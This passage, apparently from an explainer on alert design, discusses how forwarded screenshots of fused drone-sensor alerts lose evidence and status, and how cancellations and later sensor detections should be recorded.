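The school detectors used video alone, so a screenshot kept much of the evidence but lost the status. A screenshot of a fused alert would lose part of the evidence too. Suppose the depot guard forwards a picture of the speck above the trees. The precinct doesn't receive the whine, which contributed most of the score, or the warning that the microphone is unreliable in tonight's wind. An officer who sees only a speck might ignore a real drone. Another might take the picture as confirmation of what the guard said on the phone, although the camera's result was only 0.40.

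It would be safer to forward a link to the alert's record, with the recordings from each sensor and the current status. The vendor and the depot would have to arrange police access to the depot's system in advance. Where that isn't possible, the software could produce a single image to forward, with the time, the status and one line per sensor printed across it.

Cancelling an alert is also more complicated with several sensors. At Kenwood, the reviewers could see in the picture that there was no gun. A reviewer at the depot who sees a bird on the video has explained the speck but not the sound. The status should record what the reviewer checked, for example "cancelled 02:09: bird on camera, sound not reviewed". Omnilert's principle that a cancelled alert stays cancelled is sound for a picture that people have examined, but it shouldn't apply to evidence that arrives later. If the radar picks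 up an object two minutes after the cancellation, the system should raise a new alert that refers to the cancelled one.
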